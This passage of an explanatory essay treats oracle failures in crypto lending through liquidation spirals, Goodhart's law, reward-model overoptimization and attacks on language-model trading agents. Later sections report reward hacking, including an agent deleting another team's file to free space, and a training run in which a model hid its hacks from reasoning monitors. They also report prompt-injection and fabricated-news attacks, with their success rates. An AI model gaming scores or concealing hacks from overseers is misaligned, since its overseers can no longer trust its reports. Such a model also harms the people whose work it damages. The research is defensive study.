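At Moonwell and Aave, the liquidations had almost no effect on the reported price, because the error lay in a formula or a stored number. Many oracles instead report the price in a market where liquidators also sell the collateral they seize. Each sale then lowers the price the contract acts on next, so one liquidation can cause another, which is called a liquidation spiral.

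The pool in the earlier example holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, so each token costs $1. Suppose five borrowers have each pledged 4,000 tokens as collateral, and their loans can be liquidated when the price falls below $0.95, $0.90, $0.85, $0.80 and $0.75 respectively. Someone sells 3,000 tokens for an ordinary reason. Each time the price falls below a loan's threshold, a liquidator seizes the collateral and sells it into the pool.

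| Event | Tokens sold so far | Price afterwards | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | 3,000 | $0.943 | $0.95 |
| First liquidation | 7,000 | $0.873 | $0.90 |
| Second liquidation | 11,000 | $0.812 | $0.85 |
| Third liquidation | 15,000 | $0.756 | $0.80 |
| Fourth liquidation | 19,000 | $0.706 | $0.75 |
| Fifth liquidation | 23,000 | $0.661 | none left |

A sale that lowered the price by 6% ends with the price down 34% and all five loans liquidated. If each borrower had pledged only 1,000 tokens, the first liquidation would have brought the price to $0.925 and the process would have stopped. Other traders can also stop it by buying faster than the liquidators sell.

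The oracle reports the market price correctly at every step, but the five borrowers' 20,000 tokens, valued at $20,000 at the start, bring in only about $15,800 when liquidators sell them this way.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. The strategic classification model described earlier is a special case. The general theory also covers loops in which no one is trying to influence the prediction.

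In ordinary machine learning, the distribution of the data doesn't depend on the model's adjustable numbers, θ. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of the data once the model is in use. If the designers retrain the model on the new data, its predictions change, the world responds again, and so on.

Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it expects more defaults, and the higher interest causes some borrowers to default. Let the actual default rate be 10% plus half of the predicted rate. If the lender starts by predicting 10%, the actual rate is 15%. After retraining its model on that result, the lender predicts 15%, and the actual rate is 17.5%. The next round gives 18.75%, and the rate approaches 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. There the model predicts the default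 rate exactly, but half of the defaults happen only because of its predictions.

Now suppose the actual rate is 10% plus 1.2 times the prediction. Starting from 10%, the successive rates are 22%, 36.4% and 53.7%, and they keep rising until every borrower defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the slope of the training error responds to a change in the data or the model, and γ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point. With squared error, as in this example, β and γ are equal, so the loop settles when the multiplier is below 1.

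The liquidation example depends on a similar comparison, between how far a sale lowers the price and the five-cent gap between loan thresholds. At first, selling 4,000 tokens lowers the price by about seven cents, enough to reach the next loan's threshold, while selling 1,000 lowers it by less than two. The theorem does not apply directly to a lending contract, because the contract's rule is fixed and is not retrained. The feedback runs only through the price.

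### A simulated market of AI traders

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what happens when many traders built on large language models watch the same price. The study is part of a framework they call FARSIGHT.

In an initial test, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 market descriptions three times and had to buy, sell or hold. Each description gave a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, and half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. With that report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, almost always the whole position. Without it, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but also bought shares after a fall if it had only just acquired the position.

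Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simulated agents with these habits into a market for one stock, worth a constant $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the delay they had measured in a popular trading design. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100 and sold whenever it rose above. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times.

One of the shocks was a large sale from outside the group of agents, about as severe as the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Without any agents, the price fell 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents it fell 17.3%, and with 800 it fell 23.7%. As in the liquidation spiral, the falling price made the agents sell, and their sales lowered the price further. The result depended on the model. With 400 Gemini agents the price fell 10.8%, and Luna agents did not deepen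 the fall. Quicker decisions did not help, as the price fell 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds.

A single fake headline also caused a crash, defined as a price fall of at least 5%, in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used. The agents caused it by selling at nearly the same time. Together they held 120,000 shares, and nearly all of them sold within four minutes of the headline, when the price fell about 9.6%. An outside sale of the same size, spread over ten minutes, lowered the price in the same market by only 2.6%. Feedback was not the main cause here, because Luna agents, which ignore prices, crashed the market too.

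Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including a fake press release that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 2000. All three models sold everything after reading it, and 200 agents all running the same model crashed the market in 92% of runs, whichever model they used.

These numbers depend on assumptions about the market. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to produce a crash in every run. Real traders also do not all act on the same timetable. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. To check the simplified agents, Wang and Saxena had the Luna model itself make the decisions after the headline, and the market crashed about as often.

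They tested three controls, which worked as follows with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Fall after the fake headline | Fall in the outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Stop any agent that has lost 3% from trading | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Ignore a headline until a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit together | 1.1% | 9.2% |

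The freeze and the loss limit together removed both effects for all three models, and they still worked when Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents. Both safeguards operate outside the language model, so they work without waiting for its reasoning or depending on what it has read. Checking the headline prevented only the crash that the headline caused. Wang and Saxena also simulated the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. It never started after the fake headline because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which also fell.

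None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. The freeze has a drawback, because the agents' ordinary trades can set it off. In a calm hour, it interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

The loss limit worked because it stopped the agents from trading and left their shares unsold. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, an order that sells the position once the loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Liquidation in a lending contract works much like a stop-loss, but a lender cannot safely replace it with a halt, because a loan that nobody liquidates can turn into bad debt if the fall in price is real.

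## Goodhart effects: when a price becomes something to optimize

A contract that lends against a reported price gives its users a reason to push that price as high as possible. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

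Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives a banking example. If a regulator requires banks to hold 3% reserves under an exact definition, accountants rearrange the balance sheets to meet that definition, and the figure becomes a poorer guide to whether a bank is sound.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. For a lender, the goal is the target quantity and the measure is the signal. The definition excludes oracle failures that did not involve optimization, such as the wrong prices produced by Moonwell's missing multiplication and Aave's misfiring cap.

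In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal permits every state in which the measure reaches some threshold. A lending contract likewise permits any loan whose collateral has a high enough reported value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between the measure and the goal can fail, which they call adversarial, regressional, causal and extremal.

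### How the four forms fit oracle failures

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law fits price manipulation best. In this form, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's makes the measure stop tracking what the regulator wants. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a bounty that British authorities in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The regulator ties a reward to the measure, and someone finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored, often because it had never varied. In the attack on Mango Markets, the ignored cause was one trader's purchases in a thin market, and the reward was the loan.

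Forgery also meets the definition, because Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades. But Strathern's wording doesn't fit forgery well. During the Ostium attack, the market price of bitcoin was as good a measure as it had been the day before. The attacker replaced the report of that price, so choosing a better measure would not have helped Ostium.

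The regressional form can occur without an attacker or any change in price, because anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for upward errors. Suppose a lender accepts 200 different tokens as collateral, and their reported prices are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%. A borrower who looks for the most overpriced token will typically find one priced about 2.7% too high. A lender that lends 75% of reported value can ignore an error of that size.

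The problem grows when some estimates are much noisier than others. An example on Arbital has five options that are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will get one of the losing five about nine times in ten. A lender that lists a rarely traded token adds an option of the second kind.

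In the causal form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The liquidation spiral is similar, because the sales that a low price triggers push the price lower. But it fits the causal form only partly, because the collateral's sale value fell along with its price, so the price remained a fair measure of what the next few tokens would sell for. Even when no liquidation has started, the price is a poor measure of what all the tokens would sell for.

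### What a large holding would fetch

The extremal form occurs when a measure reaches values far outside the range where people observed its relationship to the goal. Lenders usually value collateral at price times quantity. The pool from the earlier examples, which holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, shows where this method stops working.

Selling q tokens into a pool of X tokens and Y dollars must leave the product XY unchanged, so XY/(X + q) dollars remain and the seller receives Yq/(X + q). This is a fraction X/(X + q) of the reported value.

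| Tokens sold | Reported value | Dollars raised | Share of reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $990 | 99% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $9,091 | 91% |
| 33,333 | $33,333 | $25,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 | 10% |

Nobody has manipulated the $1 price reported in every row, and a small seller would get that price. But selling a holding, however large, cannot raise more than the $100,000 in the pool.

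If the contract lends 75% of reported value, the third row is the break-even point. Someone with 900,000 tokens could sell them for $90,000, or pledge them as collateral, borrow $675,000 and never repay the loan. The lender would be $585,000 short without any manipulation, forgery or error in the price.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure "model insufficiency". Their example is a formula that leaves out higher-order terms because they are tiny in the available data. Price times quantity also leaves out such terms. The first is the price times q²/X, which is about $10 on a sale of 1,000 tokens but as large as the whole reported value on a sale of 100,000.

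Manipulation makes the approximation worse. When the attacker in the earlier example pushed the price to $25, the pool held only 20,000 tokens and $500,000. A lender that seized the 100,000 pledged tokens and sold them at once, before anyone else traded, would raise about $417,000. The lender would lose over $1 million on its $1.5 million loan, even if the false price never fell back on its own.

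These figures assume a quick sale in a single pool. A liquidator who sells slowly, or in several markets, will do better if new buyers arrive in the meantime. Holders of the dollar token USDR had the same problem even without an exchange pool, because its reserve could pay only some of them.

### When harder selection helps and when it hurts

Most measures are slightly wrong most of the time, and people use them successfully. Their rare, large errors determine whether it is safe to optimize hard for them.

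Suppose a market has 20,000 tokens, half worth $1 and half worth $2. A buyer who wants the $2 tokens sees only reported prices, which are normally off by up to 40 cents in either direction. Tokens picked at random are worth $1.50 on average. The table shows what the buyer gets by accepting only tokens above a certain reported price, depending on which large errors also occur.

| Large errors | Average worth, reported above $1.50 | Average worth, reported above $500 |
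|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | no such tokens |
| 10 tokens of each kind reported $1,000 too high | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| 100 of the $1 tokens and one $2 token reported $1,000 too high | $1.99 | $1.01 |

A threshold of $1.50 works almost perfectly in all three cases. In the first case, which has no large errors, the buyer can raise the threshold to $2.30, for example, and still get only $2 tokens. In the second, a very high threshold is no better than picking at random, because it selects tokens with large errors and the errors are unrelated to worth. In the third, it is worse than random. A buyer who tested the measure only at $1.50 could hardly tell the cases apart.

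In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error, at first assumed to be independent of the goal. They then keep only the options with the highest values of M and examine how G changes as the selection becomes stricter. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

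When errors are normally distributed, very large errors almost never happen. If the goal is also normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add that the goal keeps rising, and call this case "benign". For instance, if the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point on the measure comes with about 0.8 extra points of the goal.

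With a power law, errors twice as large might always be one-eighth as common, so there is no size at which they effectively stop. If the goal cannot exceed some maximum, stricter selection on the measure first raises the goal and then lowers it, until the selected options are no better than random ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this decline a strong Goodhart effect. They also study errors that thin out exponentially, an intermediate case in which stricter selection eventually stops helping a bounded goal but does no harm. If the goal has a power-law tail too, the heavier tail dominates at the extremes, so the measure becomes more reliable there when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's.

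One rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would be pleased with, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce the large errors that their theorems require.

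Majka and El-Mhamdi show that lighter-tailed errors can do more harm than heavier-tailed ones when the error depends on the goal. In their example, large errors go together with low values of the goal, as in the last row of the table, and strict selection drives the goal toward zero, faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold on the measure cuts the expected goal to a quarter for one heavy-tailed error, but to a sixteenth for a lighter one. With a lighter tail, an error of a given size occurs only where the goal is very low, so it is a stronger sign of a bad option. Predicting the effect of strict selection therefore requires knowing both how often large errors happen and at what values of the goal they happen.

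### Prices that are wrong by factors of thousands

Neither paper studies price oracles, so applying the theorems to oracles is an inference. The incidents described so far suggest that oracle errors are heavy-tailed. A working price feed is usually off by a fraction of a percent, but Nostra's price for NSTR was about 8,306 times too high by one estimate, and Bonzo's price for SAUCE was wrong by about twelve orders of magnitude. The amount collateral can sell for has no comparable tail, because buyers have only so much money.

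A contract that lends in proportion to the reported value of collateral selects strictly for high reports, because it makes its largest loans against them. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans of $75, each against collateral worth $100. If the price is correct for 99.999% of the loans but too high by Nostra's factor of 8,306 for the remaining one, that borrower can take out about $623,000, or 8% of everything the lender has lent.

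Large errors are also most likely for thinly traded tokens, which are the hardest to sell, so a huge reported value is often a sign that the collateral is worth very little. That makes lending more like the last row of the table than the second.

A handful of incidents cannot establish a power law, and the theorems hold only for specific distributions. They also treat errors as random, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious actors to future work. Because an attacker can cause a large error deliberately, the theorems probably understate the danger of manipulation and forgery. They are more accurate for accidents like Moonwell's.

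The heavy tail also makes combining several metrics less effective as a remedy. *Could we hedge Goodhart?*, a short forum post, calls smart contracts "prime Goodhart territory" because they need clear metrics to settle automatically. It suggests weighting several metrics equally, as an investor spreads money across assets. This works well against small, independent errors but does little against a very large one, as the averaging in Nostra's oracle showed.

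### Whether the proxy is at fault

One could object that the trouble comes from what people do with proxies, not from the proxies themselves. People measure health by step counts and education by test scores because health and education are hard to measure directly, and price times quantity is an excellent guide to the value of 1,000 tokens.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that proxies can be useful and that maximizing one may improve matters for a while, but that under plausible conditions, maximizing any fixed proxy eventually does harm. Neth builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of them. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because resources spent on an omitted feature could have raised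 the proxy instead.

In Neth's example, the true value of an outcome is the sum of its happiness (x) and beauty (y), and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness will push it to 4.25 and leave no beauty, so the total is also 4.25. This is a loss if they started with 3 of each, but a small gain if they started with 2 of each, even though the proxy omits half of what matters.

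The harm therefore depends on the starting state. Neth's condition is that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any world where it fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. When that holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than doing nothing, although the theorem does not show how soon.

A lender that values collateral by multiplying price by quantity omits the depth of the market. Anyone trying to maximize the reported value of that collateral does best where depth is lowest, and the Nostra attacker used a tiny pool. Neth's model predicts this push toward shallow markets, although it was not written about attackers.

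Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. That requires someone who can tell when this is happening and has the power and time to stop. Moonwell's risk manager could tell almost at once but had no power to halt the liquidations.

The objection refutes any claim that a lender should not use prices. It also fits the pool example, where the proxy worked up to about 33,000 tokens and failed beyond that. But a lending contract with no limit on loan size gives everyone a reason to exceed that amount, so its designers share the blame with the people who do.

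### Learned systems that optimize a score

Developers often train language models on a score of this kind. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn higher predicted scores. The reward model's score is the signal, and what people would actually prefer is the target quantity.

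Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when this training goes on too long. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. As training raised the score from a small model, the score from the large one first rose and then fell. Neth notes that the curve matches the one in the happiness and beauty example. The language models in that experiment are now very old, but developers still train models on imperfect scores.

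In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the tail theorems to argue that nobody can measure the tail of the error in a general-purpose AI's training score, or say in advance when further training becomes harmful, because nobody can write down everything people want from such a system as a formula. They consider such harm a plausible default because the score omits so much, and they call for a firm limit on how far developers optimize these systems.

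The first step of this argument is stronger than the second. A lender can compare past reported prices with what collateral later sold for, but no such record exists for human preferences in general. The second step is weaker because an unknown tail could be light or heavy.

Rates of cheating on a measure also vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the score without properly doing the job. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model went through 25 scenarios, with every variant repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.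 The test measured only the space freed, but the goal was to free space without harming anyone's work.

One of the strongest models available had the lowest rate of cheating, which suggests that more optimization does not always lead to more cheating. Developers can evidently train against reward hacking with some success, at least in situations that testers have thought of. But the rate of detected cheating is itself a measure, and an accident at Google shows what can happen when training optimizes such a measure directly.

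Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it in any released model.

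During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

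Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and mentioned 89 of the hacks. If hacking rose by the same 26% as its traces in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end, of which the model mentioned 80. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model describing its hacks in fewer or different words. Anyone who judged the run by that drop would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

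This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal form of Goodhart's law, in the version where the regulator sets the measure directly. It is a clearer case than any of the oracle failures. Google's own training process changed the words its developers relied on without changing the behavior those words were supposed to reveal.

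## Adversarial inputs: false evidence given to learned agents

The learned systems described so far went wrong because training optimized an imperfect score. A system can also go wrong after training, when someone chooses its input to make it act wrongly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial, and a manipulated token price is one example. But much of the research on adversarial inputs has dealt with photographs, where systems fail in a different way.

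### Photographs that a classifier misreads

An image classifier is a learned system that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "dog". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier return a wrong label of their choice. For every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. One well-known network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

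When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes roughly a sixteenth as large, chosen to mislead the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. A system's record with accidental errors is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle deliberate ones.

Nobody has solved this problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of small test pictures correctly, but none when an attacker can change every color value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the pictures that the network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, and some look like pure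 noise. The paper explains the failure by arguing that these pictures fill so much of the space of possible pictures that some lie very close to any photograph of a dog.

A person still sees a dog in the altered photograph, so the input contains enough information for the right answer, and a better classifier would fix the error. In an oracle attack, the input itself is wrong. If an oracle reports $10,000 for a token that would sell for $100, a lending contract can process that number correctly and still make a bad loan. Improving the contract wouldn't help if it received only the same number, because the true price can't be recovered from it.

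Small changes can flip a contract's decision too, if a loan is already close to its liquidation threshold. Anyone can identify those loans from the code, whereas a neural network's weights don't show which inputs it will misread. Hand-written programs do sometimes misread their input. At Bonzo, the verifier accepted a malformed price update because it skipped a check, which resembles an adversarial example more than most oracle attacks do. The lending contract that relied on the verifier then read the false price correctly.

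### False instructions and false evidence

Agents built on large language models read text, and an attacker can use that text to give them false instructions or false evidence.

Planting false instructions is called prompt injection. For example, an email might tell the assistant summarizing it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's cyber security agency, explains that this can work because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, the text a model receives.

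Information injection means planting false evidence and leaving the agent to draw its own conclusion. People fall for it too. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Although the post contained no instruction to sell, US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

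Prompt injection tries to replace the rule an agent acts on, while information injection leaves the rule alone and supplies a false signal. An oracle attack also leaves the rule alone, so it is a form of information injection in which the false signal is a number rather than text. Prompt injection has no close equivalent in a price feed, because the price field holds only a number, which cannot rewrite the loan contract.

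Fabricated news is forgery by the definition used so far, because the company it describes has not changed. It is much easier to deliver than a forged price. Ostium's attacker needed access to internal systems to make the contracts accept a false report, whereas anyone can post on a social network that a trading agent reads.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) explains why false evidence is so hard to catch. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested can have the same wording as a true one, so an agent that has only the text cannot tell whether the arrest happened. A contract that has only a price likewise cannot tell whether someone has manipulated that price.

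### A trading agent that reads fabricated news

Wang and Saxena, who also ran the simulated market of AI traders, measured how often false text changed one agent's trades. The agent received a stock's price, technical indicators (summaries of recent price movements), its own position and news. It had to buy, sell or hold, and choose the number of shares. Across all their experiments, they collected about 10,000 decisions, most of them on 15 US stocks.

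For the main comparison, they wrote 25 pieces of false evidence and 20 prompt injections, and tried each ten times on every stock. An attack succeeded if the agent's action or number of shares differed from its decision without the added text. The original decisions did not change in 150 repeats without added text, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the results.

| Added text | Decisions changed |
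|---|---|
| False evidence, all kinds | 62% |
| A specific false fact | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources apparently agreeing | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| Prompt injection, all kinds | 14% |
| Posing as someone in authority (the most effective kind) | 23% |

Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's fixed goal. An order to ignore its instructions does not fit that goal, whereas news is what the agent is supposed to act on. The comparison slightly understates the threat from prompt injection, because a quarter of those texts tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Without them, the rate is 16%. A low rate here also does not make prompt injection a minor threat in general, because a false instruction can exploit much more in an agent that can send email or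 payments.

Two of the false facts, each about 30 words long, changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. One was that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other was that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Repeated runs on one stock are nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena count each stock as one observation. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

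When a story named a different company from the one the agent was trading, the agent's decision changed in only 7% of runs, and most of those cases involved companies in related businesses. So the agent considered which company a story was about but not whether the story was true. Mixing as many as 240 ordinary headlines into the feed did not protect it from a false report, although none of those headlines contradicted the report.

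Success also depended on what the agent was about to do. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy, since the real indicators already supported buying. False facts changed 69% and 100% of decisions in those two situations. A lending contract's response similarly depends on its state. Aave's 2.85% price error mattered only for loans with very thin margins. No attack changed the agent's decision once it owned the stock, but it was going to sell anyway, so this is not evidence of resistance.

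### How far the result extends

The agent was deliberately simple, with about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Wang and Saxena argue that small investors would choose a fast, cheap model because news loses its trading value within minutes. They may be right, but an AI agent can have a search tool. Theirs had none, so it could only act on the text or ignore it.

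The 150 repeated decisions used as controls had no added text, so they cannot show whether any extra news item, true or false, would have changed the agent's decision. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested this on systems that forecast share prices and other events, using newer models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. On stock questions, a fabricated article changed 64% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same place changed 22%. Among stock forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the fabricated article, adding the article reversed 82%, while simply rerunning the forecast reversed 17%.

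Subtler falsehoods influence agents less. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real news and gave it to a Bitcoin-trading agent with a memory of earlier decisions. On average, 69% of the news items it retrieved were false, but only 26.67% of its decisions changed. The attack also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, so this figure does not measure the effect of false evidence alone. Zhang and Stadie found that a real article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, less than half the rate for an invented article.

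The financial damage in Wang and Saxena's study was small and did not always fall on the victim. A single false item left the agent slightly richer on average. A sustained campaign of optimistic news, replayed over two months of real prices, left it $1,309 better off on a $10,000 account, mainly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. The result of the agent's trades depended on the market, which the attacker did not control. A lending contract given a false price pays the attacker directly, whereas a trading agent given false news buys shares from strangers at the market price. The attacker then gains only by trading on the small price movement that follows. Wang and Saxena put that gain at $5 to $20 per agent, but the total matters more when many agents read the same false story and trade together, as in the simulated crashes.

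### Larger models and teams of models

A better model can still be fooled by false facts. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks, including the two false facts, on five stocks. Fake indicator panels and fake agreement between sources had no effect on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. They attribute this to the conflict with the real indicators in the same prompt. The false facts conflicted with nothing in the prompt, and they changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions.

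GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its decision in 45% of runs, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%, but in a different pattern. The false facts had no effect on its decisions about the two stocks it didn't hold, but changed between a third and all of its decisions about the three it already held. Fake panels worked 60% of the time. These figures are rough because each combination was run only three times, and all of these models are well behind the current ones.

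The false item's position and label also affected the results. In most experiments, Wang and Saxena placed it at the end of the news and labelled it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, never changed its decision under those conditions, so a test using only labelled attacks would have made it look immune. When they put the same items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines, it changed its decision in 46% of runs, and three other models did so in 60% to 72%.

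Wang and Saxena also tried dividing the work among several copies of the model, each with its own role. They gave the teams one text of each kind on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One model | 75% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

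Debate failed because the analysts came to agree on the false story and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation. With an aggregator, the false story still appeared in an analyst's or the aggregator's output in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not change its decision.

The 9% figure may make that arrangement look better than it is, because a team that rarely trades would also score well. Without an attack, this team traded on only one of the eight stocks, as did the single model. More importantly, Wang and Saxena did not test the team on true breaking news. A team that disregards a false report of an arrest will probably also disregard a true report that reads exactly the same.

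### Corrupted prices and account records

Trading agents read more than news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also corrupted the agent's price data, its instructions and the records of its own account. They replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US-listed stocks, gave each agent $5,000 and charged no trading fees. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

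| What Yan and colleagues corrupted | Adaptive agent's return, clean and corrupted | Procedural agent's return, clean and corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59%, 5.26% | no matching clean run, 5.83% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.81%, 0.89% | 0.91%, 0.57% |
| Stored history of its trades | 7.81%, 1.88% | 0.99%, −0.17% |
| Its reported current holdings | 7.81%, 9.83% | 0.91%, −61.02% |

False news cut the adaptive agent's return by more than half, to below the 7.81% it earned with no news. Yan and colleagues consider the procedural agent fairly resistant to false news, but the 5.83% is hard to interpret because the agent's returns without an attack were only about 1% in the other tests. The damage from corrupted instructions is compatible with the 14% for prompt injection, because Yan and colleagues rewrote the agent's own instructions, while Wang and Saxena's attacker could only add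 text to the news.

Of these results, the 61% loss most closely resembles an oracle failure. Yan and colleagues made the procedural agent's account report the same holdings of certain stocks no matter how many shares the agent had sold. At each rebalancing, the agent saw the same shares and sold them again. Because the rules allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises), the agent built up an enormous bet against a rising market. The fixed stages that had limited its risk in the other tests did not help, because they relied on the false holdings.

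The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. Its account always showed that it held none of a particular stock, so it kept buying. The stock went up, and the agent earned more than it had without the attack. Judging by the month's return alone, an observer would have thought the attack helped the agent. Zhang and Stadie found the same problem in forecasting, where fabricated articles changed average accuracy only from 48% to 52%. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The forecasts mostly followed the attacker's guess, which was right about half the time.

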